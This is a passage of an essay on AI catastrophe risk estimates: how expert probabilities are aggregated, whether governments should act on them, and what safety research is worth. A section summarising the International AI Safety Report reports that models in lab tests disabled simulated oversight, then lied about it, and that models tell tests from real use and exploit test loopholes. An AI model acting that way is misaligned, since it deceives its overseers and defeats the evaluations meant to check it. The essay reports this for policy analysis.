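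Shared information affects which formula to use, as well as the sample size. When experts start from the same probability and then find independent evidence, the right formula multiplies the strength of their evidence. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two people start at 50%, investigate separately and both arrive at 25%. Their combined estimate should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and gone up to 25%, it should be 50%.

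Assuming the wrong starting point for the five experts can make the combined result badly wrong. If they all started at 50% and each found independent evidence, the combined chance of a catastrophe is about one in five million. If they started at 5%, it is 2.5%. If they started at 1%, it is 95%, because three of them must then have found separate evidence of danger. Nobody knows where AI researchers started, or how much of their evidence is independent. Tammet and colleagues warn that multiplying counts shared evidence twice, and with a thousand researchers it could count the same popular book hundreds of times.

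Dependence among researchers' answers is no reason to think the risk is lower than they say, because people who dismiss the risk may also share a source of error, such as the habit of comparing AI with earlier technologies.

### Publishing the whole distribution

A single number leaves out information that no formula can recover, but a chart of every answer shows it. If there is no room for a chart, a survey can report the shares of people who answered 0%, at least 10% and at least 50%.

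A range also helps, preferably the one covering the middle half of the answers, such as the safety leaders' 14% to 50%. The gap between the lowest and highest answers is less stable because it tends to widen as more people reply.

The economic study shows how much a median can leave out. The median economist expected that, if AI progressed rapidly, 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026. But the economists' combined forecast also gave about a one in seven chance that the figure would be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions more people out of the workforce.

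People can already quote either a median of 5% or a mean of 16.2%, whichever suits them. The main objection to publishing a distribution is that they will do the same with its two ends, and that an official who has to do a calculation needs one number. Survey organizers can make selective quoting harder by naming their main formula before they see the answers, then publishing its result alongside those of the other formulas. They can also release the anonymized answers, as the ESPAI team did in 2023, so that anyone can check how much the choice of formula matters.

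Even a full distribution may look more precise than it should. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* cites the argument that experts' knowledge of future sea levels fits too many different distributions for any one to be adequate. That applies at least as strongly to AI catastrophe. An honest summary of the five experts' answers would give 4.4%, 5% and 17.2%, with the assumption behind each. An analyst who would make the same recommendation at 4% as at 17% then doesn't need to decide which formula is best.

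## Should governments act on these probabilities?

Choosing a formula is only worthwhile if governments should use the result. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base public policy on estimates of existential risk. They make their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay for their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

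Some people hold governments to a stricter standard than private forecasters because a government has to justify its use of power. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation, but an official who stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to explain why to the people who lose out. If the reason is that forecasters put the risk at 10%, the official also has to explain where that figure came from.

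### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to defend a probability to a skeptic. The most common is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it.

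Another way is to deduce the probability from a theory that everyone accepts. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though none has ever wiped out humanity. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from those how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. There is no such theory for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on what governments and companies do.

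The only basis left for these probabilities is the forecaster's own judgment, and forecasters disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Governments can't use track records to decide whom to believe, because scores hardly distinguish between small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if a forecaster's only fault were never giving a probability below 1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect this reliably from her Brier scores.

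They also suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave out the reasons estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. Assigning the burden of proof this way is a bad way to estimate a risk, though it may be a good rule for passing laws. The argument also applies much less to policies that restrict nobody, such as funding research.

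Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 5% over 2% or 10% the way an insurer can justify a premium. But the lack of past cases and theory is no evidence that the risk is small, since an estimate of 0.01% would be just as hard to justify. They themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their AI Snake Oil essay, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if such forecasts are so unreliable.

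### Every policy is a bet

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that governments can't avoid guessing. When they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it, they act on a guess about how large its benefits and harms will be, even if nobody writes down a number.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100, and that a precaution costing 5 would be certain to prevent it. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, doing nothing costs 100*p* on average, so the precaution is worth buying when

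$$100p>5,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>5\%$$

A minister who rejects the proposal is acting as if the probability were below 5%, even if she has never estimated it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ignoring the estimates is neutral, but it doesn't show that the surveys give the right probability to act on. Grace herself thinks the best response to such rough estimates is often urgent, more careful analysis, not action based on the exact figures.

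Her other reply is that a wide spread of honest guesses shows that it was a mistake to assume AI would be safe. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were right to put the risk at 0.12%, and gives a 10% chance that the concerned group was right to put it at 20%. Her own estimate should then be

$$0.9\times 0.12\%+0.1\times 20\%\approx 2.1\%$$

Her estimate would fall below 1% only if she were more than 95% sure that the skeptics were right. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that experts' hunches about extinction are no better than anyone else's, so she can ignore both groups. But then she can't rely on the skeptics for reassurance either. The spread of estimates is therefore a good reason not to be confident that AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. An estimate of 2.1% would not justify the precaution that costs 5.

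### When the disagreement matters

The experts' estimates fall on both sides of the 5% threshold. The table shows who would buy a precaution at three prices if it were certain to work. The estimates cover somewhat different outcomes and periods, so the comparison is rough.

| Estimate | Probability | Costs 0.1 | Costs 5 | Costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, median | 0.12% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
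| XPT superforecasters, median | 0.38% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| XPT AI experts, median | 3% | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| ESPAI 2023, median | 5% | Buy | Either | Don't buy |
| ESPAI 2023, mean | 16.2% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, median | 20% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| Safety leaders 2026, median | 25% | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |

Everyone should buy the precaution at a price of 0.1 and nobody should at 30, so the disagreement matters only at prices in between. The choice of formula also matters only at some prices. For the five experts whose combined estimate ranged from 4.4% to 17.2%, it changes the decision at a price of 5, but not at 2 or 20.

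It helps to work out the threshold, the level of risk above which a policy is worthwhile, before arguing about the probability. A doctoral student who models AI risk recommends this order in a comment on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, because people only need a figure for the risk when they have a particular decision to make. If a policy is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, officials don't need to settle whether the risk is 3% or 20%. Setting the threshold first also makes it harder for them to choose an estimate that suits a policy they already wanted.

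Real precautions seldom work perfectly. If a precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk of losing *L*, it is worth buying when

$$p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

If the precaution that costs 5 removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold rises from 5% to 50%, and nobody listed in the table should take it. How well a policy works can therefore matter more than how large the risk is, but surveys of extinction risk don't cover policy effectiveness.

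Officials considering a law can ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is with the law and without it. The answers may be poor, since people are not very good at such conditional forecasts, but they are at least relevant to the decision. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought probabilities were useless for AI policy because it is unclear what "doing nothing" means, as it is not with asteroids. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say how large the risk would be without any precautions. Officials don't need that estimate, however, to compare the risk with and without a particular law.

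### Deciding without a probability

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Several decision rules try to avoid the need for a single probability. In the original example, where the precaution always works, the possible losses are:

| | A catastrophe is coming | No catastrophe is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 5 | 5 |
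| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of the precaution is a loss of 5 and the worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 100, so maximin favors the precaution. The main objection is that maximin ignores how likely the worst result is. It would favor accepting a certain loss of 99 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 100. It also has strange implications for imperfect precautions. If the precaution has even a 1% chance of failing, its worst result is a loss of 105, so maximin favors doing nothing.

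Minimax regret means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have. If a catastrophe is coming, doing nothing has a regret of 95. If no catastrophe is coming, the precaution has a regret of 5 because it was unnecessary. The rule therefore again favors the precaution.

In this example, minimax regret favors the precaution at any price below 50. Someone who thought a catastrophe was 50% likely would do the same, so using the rule doesn't really avoid choosing a probability. Adding an option that nobody should take can also change the rule's recommendation. Suppose a minister proposes a crash program to speed up AI, which would gain 95 if no catastrophe is coming and lose 200 if one is. The maximum regret is now 100 for the precaution, 95 for doing nothing and 195 for the crash program, so the rule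 now favors doing nothing over the precaution. It is hard to see why adding a bad proposal should change which of the other two options is better.

A third approach is to look for an option that does fairly well across the whole range of plausible probabilities. Suppose the range runs from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, and that there is also a cheaper measure that costs 1 and removes 70% of the risk. The average losses are:

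| | Risk of 0.12% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12 | 5 | 20 |
| Cheaper measure | 1.04 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Full precaution | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Across the range, the cheaper measure is at most 2 worse than the best option, while the full precaution can be almost 5 worse and doing nothing can be 15 worse. A government that has no idea where in the range the true value is therefore has a good reason to choose the cheaper measure.

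Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. Englander replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, which is an important addition. Even the cheaper measure fails Narayanan and Kapoor's test unless it has some other benefit, because it costs more than it saves at a risk of 0.12%. A government that used only their test would reject the measure, even though it would save 13 on average if the risk were 20%.

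The main objection to robustness is that someone has to choose the range. If the range goes up to 60%, the cheaper measure could be 14 worse than the full precaution. Leaving out 60% means judging it too unlikely to matter, which is again a judgment about probability. But choosing a range is easier than choosing one exact figure, and officials can publish the range so that others can challenge it. Of the three rules, robustness therefore seems the most useful for AI policy.

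### Would tiny probabilities take over every budget?

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God's existence is unlikely, because they stand to gain eternal happiness. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments could reason the same way about AI. Some people think extinction would be almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future generations from being born. If so, reducing even a tiny risk of extinction would matter more than anything else a government could spend money on.

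The expected loss depends heavily on whether we count future people. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive is an expected loss of eight lives, which would not dominate any budget. If we also count ten quadrillion possible future people, the expected loss is about ten million lives. A government can mostly keep such small probabilities from dominating its budget by counting only people who are alive or soon will be, but people who care about the distant future will think it is ignoring most of what is at stake.

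People usually reply that the reported probabilities of an AI catastrophe aren't tiny. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is about one in 260, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think this settles the matter, because even a 1% chance of losing billions of lives could seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. But a large expected loss justifies a measure only if the measure would prevent more expected harm than it causes, and the harm from stopping AI development would include losing benefits such as new medicines.

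The reply works for the total risk, but not always for the effect of one project. Gowers argues for the new institute he advises on the grounds that if mathematicians can lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they will save over eight million lives on average. But if they lower it by one in a billion, they will save about eight, and nobody can measure the difference. Anyone asking for money can therefore claim a small effect that would justify almost any budget. Funders can reasonably ask for evidence that a project would work, even if they accept that the overall risk is 5%.

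### How climate scientists report uncertainty

Governments already get advice on other questions that nobody can answer exactly. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2019) describes how the European Union and the US nuclear regulator used structured expert judgment on nuclear safety in the 1990s, and how the World Health Organization used it to study foodborne diseases.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has a standard vocabulary for uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Report authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. They use those two judgments to rate their confidence in the finding from "very low" to "very high". When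 they can put a number on the uncertainty, they may use a likelihood term instead.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) reports that the IPCC's sixth assessment rates sea level rise over the 21st century as "virtually certain."

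The separate scales help readers tell a 50% estimate based on good evidence from one that only reflects a lack of knowledge. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" just because they don't know. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so, explain which factors the outcome depends on, and give neither a confidence level nor a probability.

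Under these rules, a report on extinction from AI should probably say "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave out the 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would approve. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also urge authors to report what they can about unlikely outcomes with severe or irreversible effects, because officials who manage risks need to know about them. An official who reads only "limited evidence, low agreement" can't tell whether the disputed estimates are around 0.001% or 20%. It would be better to publish the range of estimates next to the label.

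The IPCC's likelihood terms would work badly for AI. They would describe a 5% chance of human extinction as "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring despite the severity of the outcome. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note that people interpret such phrases differently and often ignore their numerical definitions. *Confident, likely, or both?* cites criticism that IPCC authors applied the terms inconsistently in the fifth assessment and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

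### Morgan's conditions for asking experts

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has interviewed experts on climate change and nuclear power, is even more critical of relying on words. According to his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words proposed for its cancer guidelines. The lowest probability they would call "likely" differed between advisers by a factor of about 10,000. Some advisers used "likely" for probabilities that others called "not likely".

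Intelligence analysts have had the same problem. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how Sherman Kent used a 1951 assessment of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia to show that vague wording can mislead leaders.

But Morgan doesn't think asking for numbers is always sensible. His paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation* discusses which topics have experts who can make informed predictions. Many people know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, and Morgan is especially doubtful when the outcome depends on how people and societies behave. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends heavily on such behavior. Experts can more reliably predict whether a particular safeguard will stop a particular kind of attack.

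Where predictive experts do exist, Morgan questions them much more thoroughly than a survey can. He illustrates this with a colleague estimating how long it will take to drive to the airport. Morgan asks for the longest time first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss his flight and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. In real interviews, Morgan often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out studies that conflict with an expert's answer.

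Experts usually give ranges that are too narrow. For more than two decades, even the officially recommended range for the speed of light did not include the value that physicists now accept. ESPAI is short and doesn't challenge anyone's answers, so by Morgan's standards it is closer to a poll than to expert elicitation. The XPT and the adversarial collaboration come closer to what he recommends.

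Morgan would also rather show officials the range of experts' judgments than combine them, because a combined answer may represent nobody's view when experts rely on different theories. Officials don't need a combined figure to do a calculation, since they can repeat it for each expert, as in the table of precautions. Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It is most useful when a decision can't wait for the research to finish, as may well be the case with decisions about AI.

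### The evidence dilemma

AI now has a rough counterpart to the IPCC's assessments. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries and three international bodies. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. Neither edition recommends particular policies. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt the extinction forecasts, contributed to both editions, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser.

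Both editions of the International AI Safety Report describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to remove, while governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The evidence can also change quickly. Writing on the first edition finished on December 5, 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which did well on a reasoning test Bengio had thought was out of reach. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Within about three months of publication, METR's figure for the best system was over three hours.

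The editions differ in how they describe disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In 2025, Bengio reported that some experts thought this implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote only that some experts consider it implausible and others think it likely enough to merit attention. It is unclear whether fewer experts now think it likely or whether the sentence was only shortened. The discussion also doesn't include how many experts hold each view. If both editions had used fixed terms like the IPCC's, or polled their own contributors, readers could see whether opinion had changed.

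The second edition is better at explaining why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues break loss of control into three conditions: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. They review the evidence for each. In laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it afterwards, but Bengio and colleagues judged in 2026 that the systems of the time could not work alone for long enough to escape control. They also distinguish risks with solid evidence, such as cyberattacks, from those that rest mainly on theory, modeling and laboratory studies. This approach is close to what the IPCC's rules require when evidence is limited and agreement is low, and it gives an official more information than "5%" would. The new edition also includes forecasts of AI's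 capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

A government that waits for conclusive test results before acting may never get them, or may get reassuring results that are wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

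The evidence dilemma alone doesn't tell a government how much evidence it needs before acting. The payoff example suggests that this depends on the policy. To justify a precaution that works and costs 5, the evidence has to leave officials thinking that a catastrophe is more than 5% likely. For one that works and costs 50, the threshold is 50%. Officials could therefore reasonably decide, on the same weak evidence, to require companies to report accidents but not to ban the most advanced systems.

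## Is it worth paying for safety research before the risk is settled?

Paying for research restricts nobody, unlike a ban. Most AI researchers also want more research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. In the 2016 ESPAI, 49% of respondents thought society should prioritize such research more than it did at the time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the share rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

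The survey's definition of safety research was broad enough to include work on biased hiring software, so many of the 70% who wanted it given more priority may not have had extinction in mind. The question also asked about priority relative to the level at the time. Funding has grown several times over since 2023, and nobody knows whether the same people would still want more.

Respondents were less enthusiastic about a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you ...". For example, an AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might turn patients away. In 2023, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

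These answers are compatible because a problem can be important and still be a poor use of next year's money if nobody knows how to make progress on it or if the systems that would have it don't exist yet. About 57% of respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than others in AI, which may partly explain their answers. Someone who considers it as valuable as other problems has no objection to funding it.

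### Lowering the risk or measuring it

Safety research can lower the risk or help people find out how large it is. A better method of controlling AI systems makes people safer even if they never learn how much danger they were in. A study of whether AI systems seek power doesn't reduce the risk by itself, but it may show a government whether it needs an expensive precaution.

Gowers calculates that research that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average. The starting risk doesn't affect this figure, since going from 20% to 19.9% saves as many people on average as going from 0.2% to 0.1%. But if the research instead cuts the risk by 0.1% of its starting level, it saves fewer people. With a starting risk of 5%, for example, it would save only about 400,000 on average.

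The institute that Gowers advises, founded by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, received an initial $10 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. If a health charity could save a life for $5,000, it would save 2,000 people with that money. The institute would do better only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about one in four million. That seems a small cut, but the calculation doesn't show whether mathematicians can achieve it, and nobody can check whether a project has. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI down would do far more for safety, especially in the short term.

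### What is it worth to know?

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns something before making it. We can calculate it for the minister who faces a possible loss of 100 and can buy a perfect precaution for 5. Without further information, her average cost is 100*p* or 5, whichever is smaller. If she could find out for certain whether a catastrophe was coming, she would buy the precaution only when she needed it, at an average cost of 5*p*. Knowing is therefore worth

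$$\min(100p,\,5)-5p$$

Real research is never that conclusive, so the last column of the table assumes a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not a catastrophe is coming.

| Probability of catastrophe | Value of perfect information | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 |

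Perfect information is worth most when the probability of catastrophe is 5%, where the minister is torn between the two options. At 50% she is most unsure whether the catastrophe will happen, but she would buy the precaution anyway, and learning that she didn't need it would save her at most the 5 she would have spent. So even great uncertainty among experts makes research valuable only if it bears on a decision.

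If the minister starts at 5%, the imperfect study can change her decision. A warning raises her estimate to about 17% and she buys the precaution, while a reassuring result lowers it to 1.3% and she does nothing. If she starts at 1%, a warning raises her estimate only to 3.9%, which is too low to act on. If she starts at 50%, a reassuring result leaves her at 20%, and she buys the precaution anyway. The study is worthless to her in the last two cases, even if it is free, because neither result would change her decision.

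This study is useful only to people whose initial estimate of the risk is between about 1.3% and 17.4%. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12%, would ignore a warning, and the safety leaders, at 25%, would ignore reassurance. The median ESPAI respondent, at 5%, would benefit most from the study.

Actual research on AI catastrophe may well be less informative than this. Nobody can measure how often it gives the right answer, and the adversarial collaboration found that the answer to even a well-chosen question would change most people's views very little. The results may also arrive after the minister has to decide.

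But a government has more than one decision to make, and a finding that wouldn't change its decision about a cheap reporting rule may settle whether it adopts an expensive moratorium. If a precaution costs 30, perfect information is worth most to someone who puts the risk at 30%, and it is worth 17.5 to someone who starts at the safety leaders' estimate of 25%.

### An economist's answer

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value that American agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

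The model assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, and that there is a single moment of danger ten years from now. Without any spending, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP removes half of whatever removable risk is left. After *n* years' worth of GDP, the risk is

$$\delta = 0.5\%+0.5\%\times 0.5^{\,n}$$

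so one year's GDP lowers it from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, defend that choice for governments. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, while arguments from the distant future would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

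| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
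| Future people count, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

The best budget for safety research is smaller when spending is either very effective, because it soon removes most of the risk that can be removed, or very ineffective, because it achieves too little.

Jones then ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These averages are hard to use directly, because the best budget in each simulation assumes that all the inputs are known, and a real government has to choose one budget without knowing them.

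A bigger problem with the figures is that the model seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of that spending as a cost. By Jones's own calculation, eliminating the removable half of a 1% risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that half.

Counting all ten years has the same effect on the best budget as dividing the risk by ten. A 1% risk then justifies no spending, because the break-even risk is about 2.4%. A 5% risk, the ESPAI median, would still justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year. So the case for enormous spending still holds at the estimates many AI researchers give, but not at the 1% risk Jones uses to argue for it, unless spending works better than the baseline assumes.

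Nobody has data on how well safety research works. Under Jones's baseline, the first $10 million would lower the risk by about one in a billion. If Tsimerman's institute used that money to achieve the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in Gowers's calculation, it would be nearly a million times as effective. The true effect could lie between those figures or outside them. The first few billion dollars would probably do much more good per dollar than the baseline assumes, because funders can pick the best projects first. Jones's model is therefore a better guide to whether a country should spend several percent of GDP on the problem than to whether it should fund a research institute.

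Other economists have reached similarly large figures. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even at a risk of about 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. They call current underinvestment "colossal", comparing the 10% with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. But the 10% is what the planner would pay for complete safety, which nobody can provide, and the share of publications about safety doesn't measure the share of consumption spent on it.

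*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what reasons it might have to help them. This criticism supports using a lower risk in the model. Jones already uses 1%, a fifth of the ESPAI median, although the median covers a longer period and includes disempowerment.

### What funders spend now

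*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. The eleven funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* have budgets totaling roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026.

More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's figures are partly guesses and may count some grants twice. Its 2025 estimate for Coefficient Giving, for example, is about $50 million higher than the funder's own figure.

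The list leaves out governments, whose grants can be very small by comparison. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to $165,000 a year as part of an international program led by the UK's AI Security Institute.

It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one of the few available figures, but the 6% covers a single week and only the computing power Anthropic used for research and development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the figure doesn't measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models.

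Some have promised or demanded much more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A 2024 paper by Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026). One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, over 170 times what the eleven funders expect to give in 2026. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending a third of one percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. If companies and governments together spent ten times as much as the eleven funders, the total including the funders'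 giving would still be about $20 billion.

Safety research could hardly absorb Jones's $310 billion. Coefficient Giving reports that its growth depends mainly on staff time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. A sudden large increase in funding would probably raise salaries more than output. Jones's figure makes more sense as a budget for everything that might lower the risk, including the income a country would lose by slowing AI down.

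### Could early work miss its target?

Safety research funded before the dangerous systems exist may answer the wrong questions. *A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026 through 323 documented events. A few joined the mainstream and others faded. Funding and researchers' attention rarely coincided and were often years apart. A donor in 2010 could hardly have known which ideas would still be useful once large language models arrived.

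Funding a research direction that later fades isn't always a waste, because the people who worked on it can move to something better. Training them takes years, and a doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2032. Coefficient Giving argues that organizations also need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. As a funder, it has an interest in defending its own strategy, but anyone who has tried to build a research group would probably agree.

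Whether to wait depends on how soon dangerous systems may arrive. Suppose a safety project has a 30% chance of producing work that applies to those systems if it starts now, and a 60% chance if it starts in five years, when people know more about them. If there is an even chance that the systems arrive before the five years are up, waiting has only a 30% chance of producing useful work in time, the same as starting now. Researchers now expect powerful AI sooner than they did in 2016, so the case for waiting is weaker.

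Very short timelines change which projects are worth funding. If powerful AI arrives in three years, a doctoral student funded now will finish too late to help, and the money should go to teams already at work. Coefficient Giving has one team planning for that possibility, while its other teams hedge across different timelines.

Gan gives a more formal argument for starting early. The model covers 18 months in which an AI laboratory divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 25% to 14% if the laboratory shifts computing power from customers to safety and uses more of it early. These figures follow from assumed risks and do not estimate the real one. Early work is effective in the model because safety knowledge reduces every later danger. Much of that advantage would disappear if a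 new kind of AI made the early findings useless, which is what people who want to wait worry about.

### Money for present harms

Some critics think research on extinction takes money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of this argument. In this version, AI can threaten humanity's existence only because of human frailty, so reducing the relevant frailties would reduce the threat. We have other good reasons to reduce them, so there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

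The last step is the weak one, and the paper describes it as open to debate. People can have a good reason to make others less careless or greedy and still fail. Even if better institutions halved a 5% risk, the remaining 2.5% would be well worth studying.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about how they are connected. Price once helped lead a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk, so his view is unsurprising, but the question is fair. For instance, research on detecting when an AI system deceives its users could help prevent fraud now and a loss of control later.

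Still, a ministry that cares about both has to divide a fixed research budget, so spending another $10 million on superintelligence leaves $10 million less for studying biased algorithms. The competition is less direct among private donors. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, though it might have increased them more if it were less worried about AI. The objection is therefore strongest against public funding for research that would be useful only if superintelligence arrived.

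### Safety work that speeds AI up

Research aimed at safety can still make AI more powerful. A method that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes the model easier to sell, and its developer can spend the revenue on building a stronger one.

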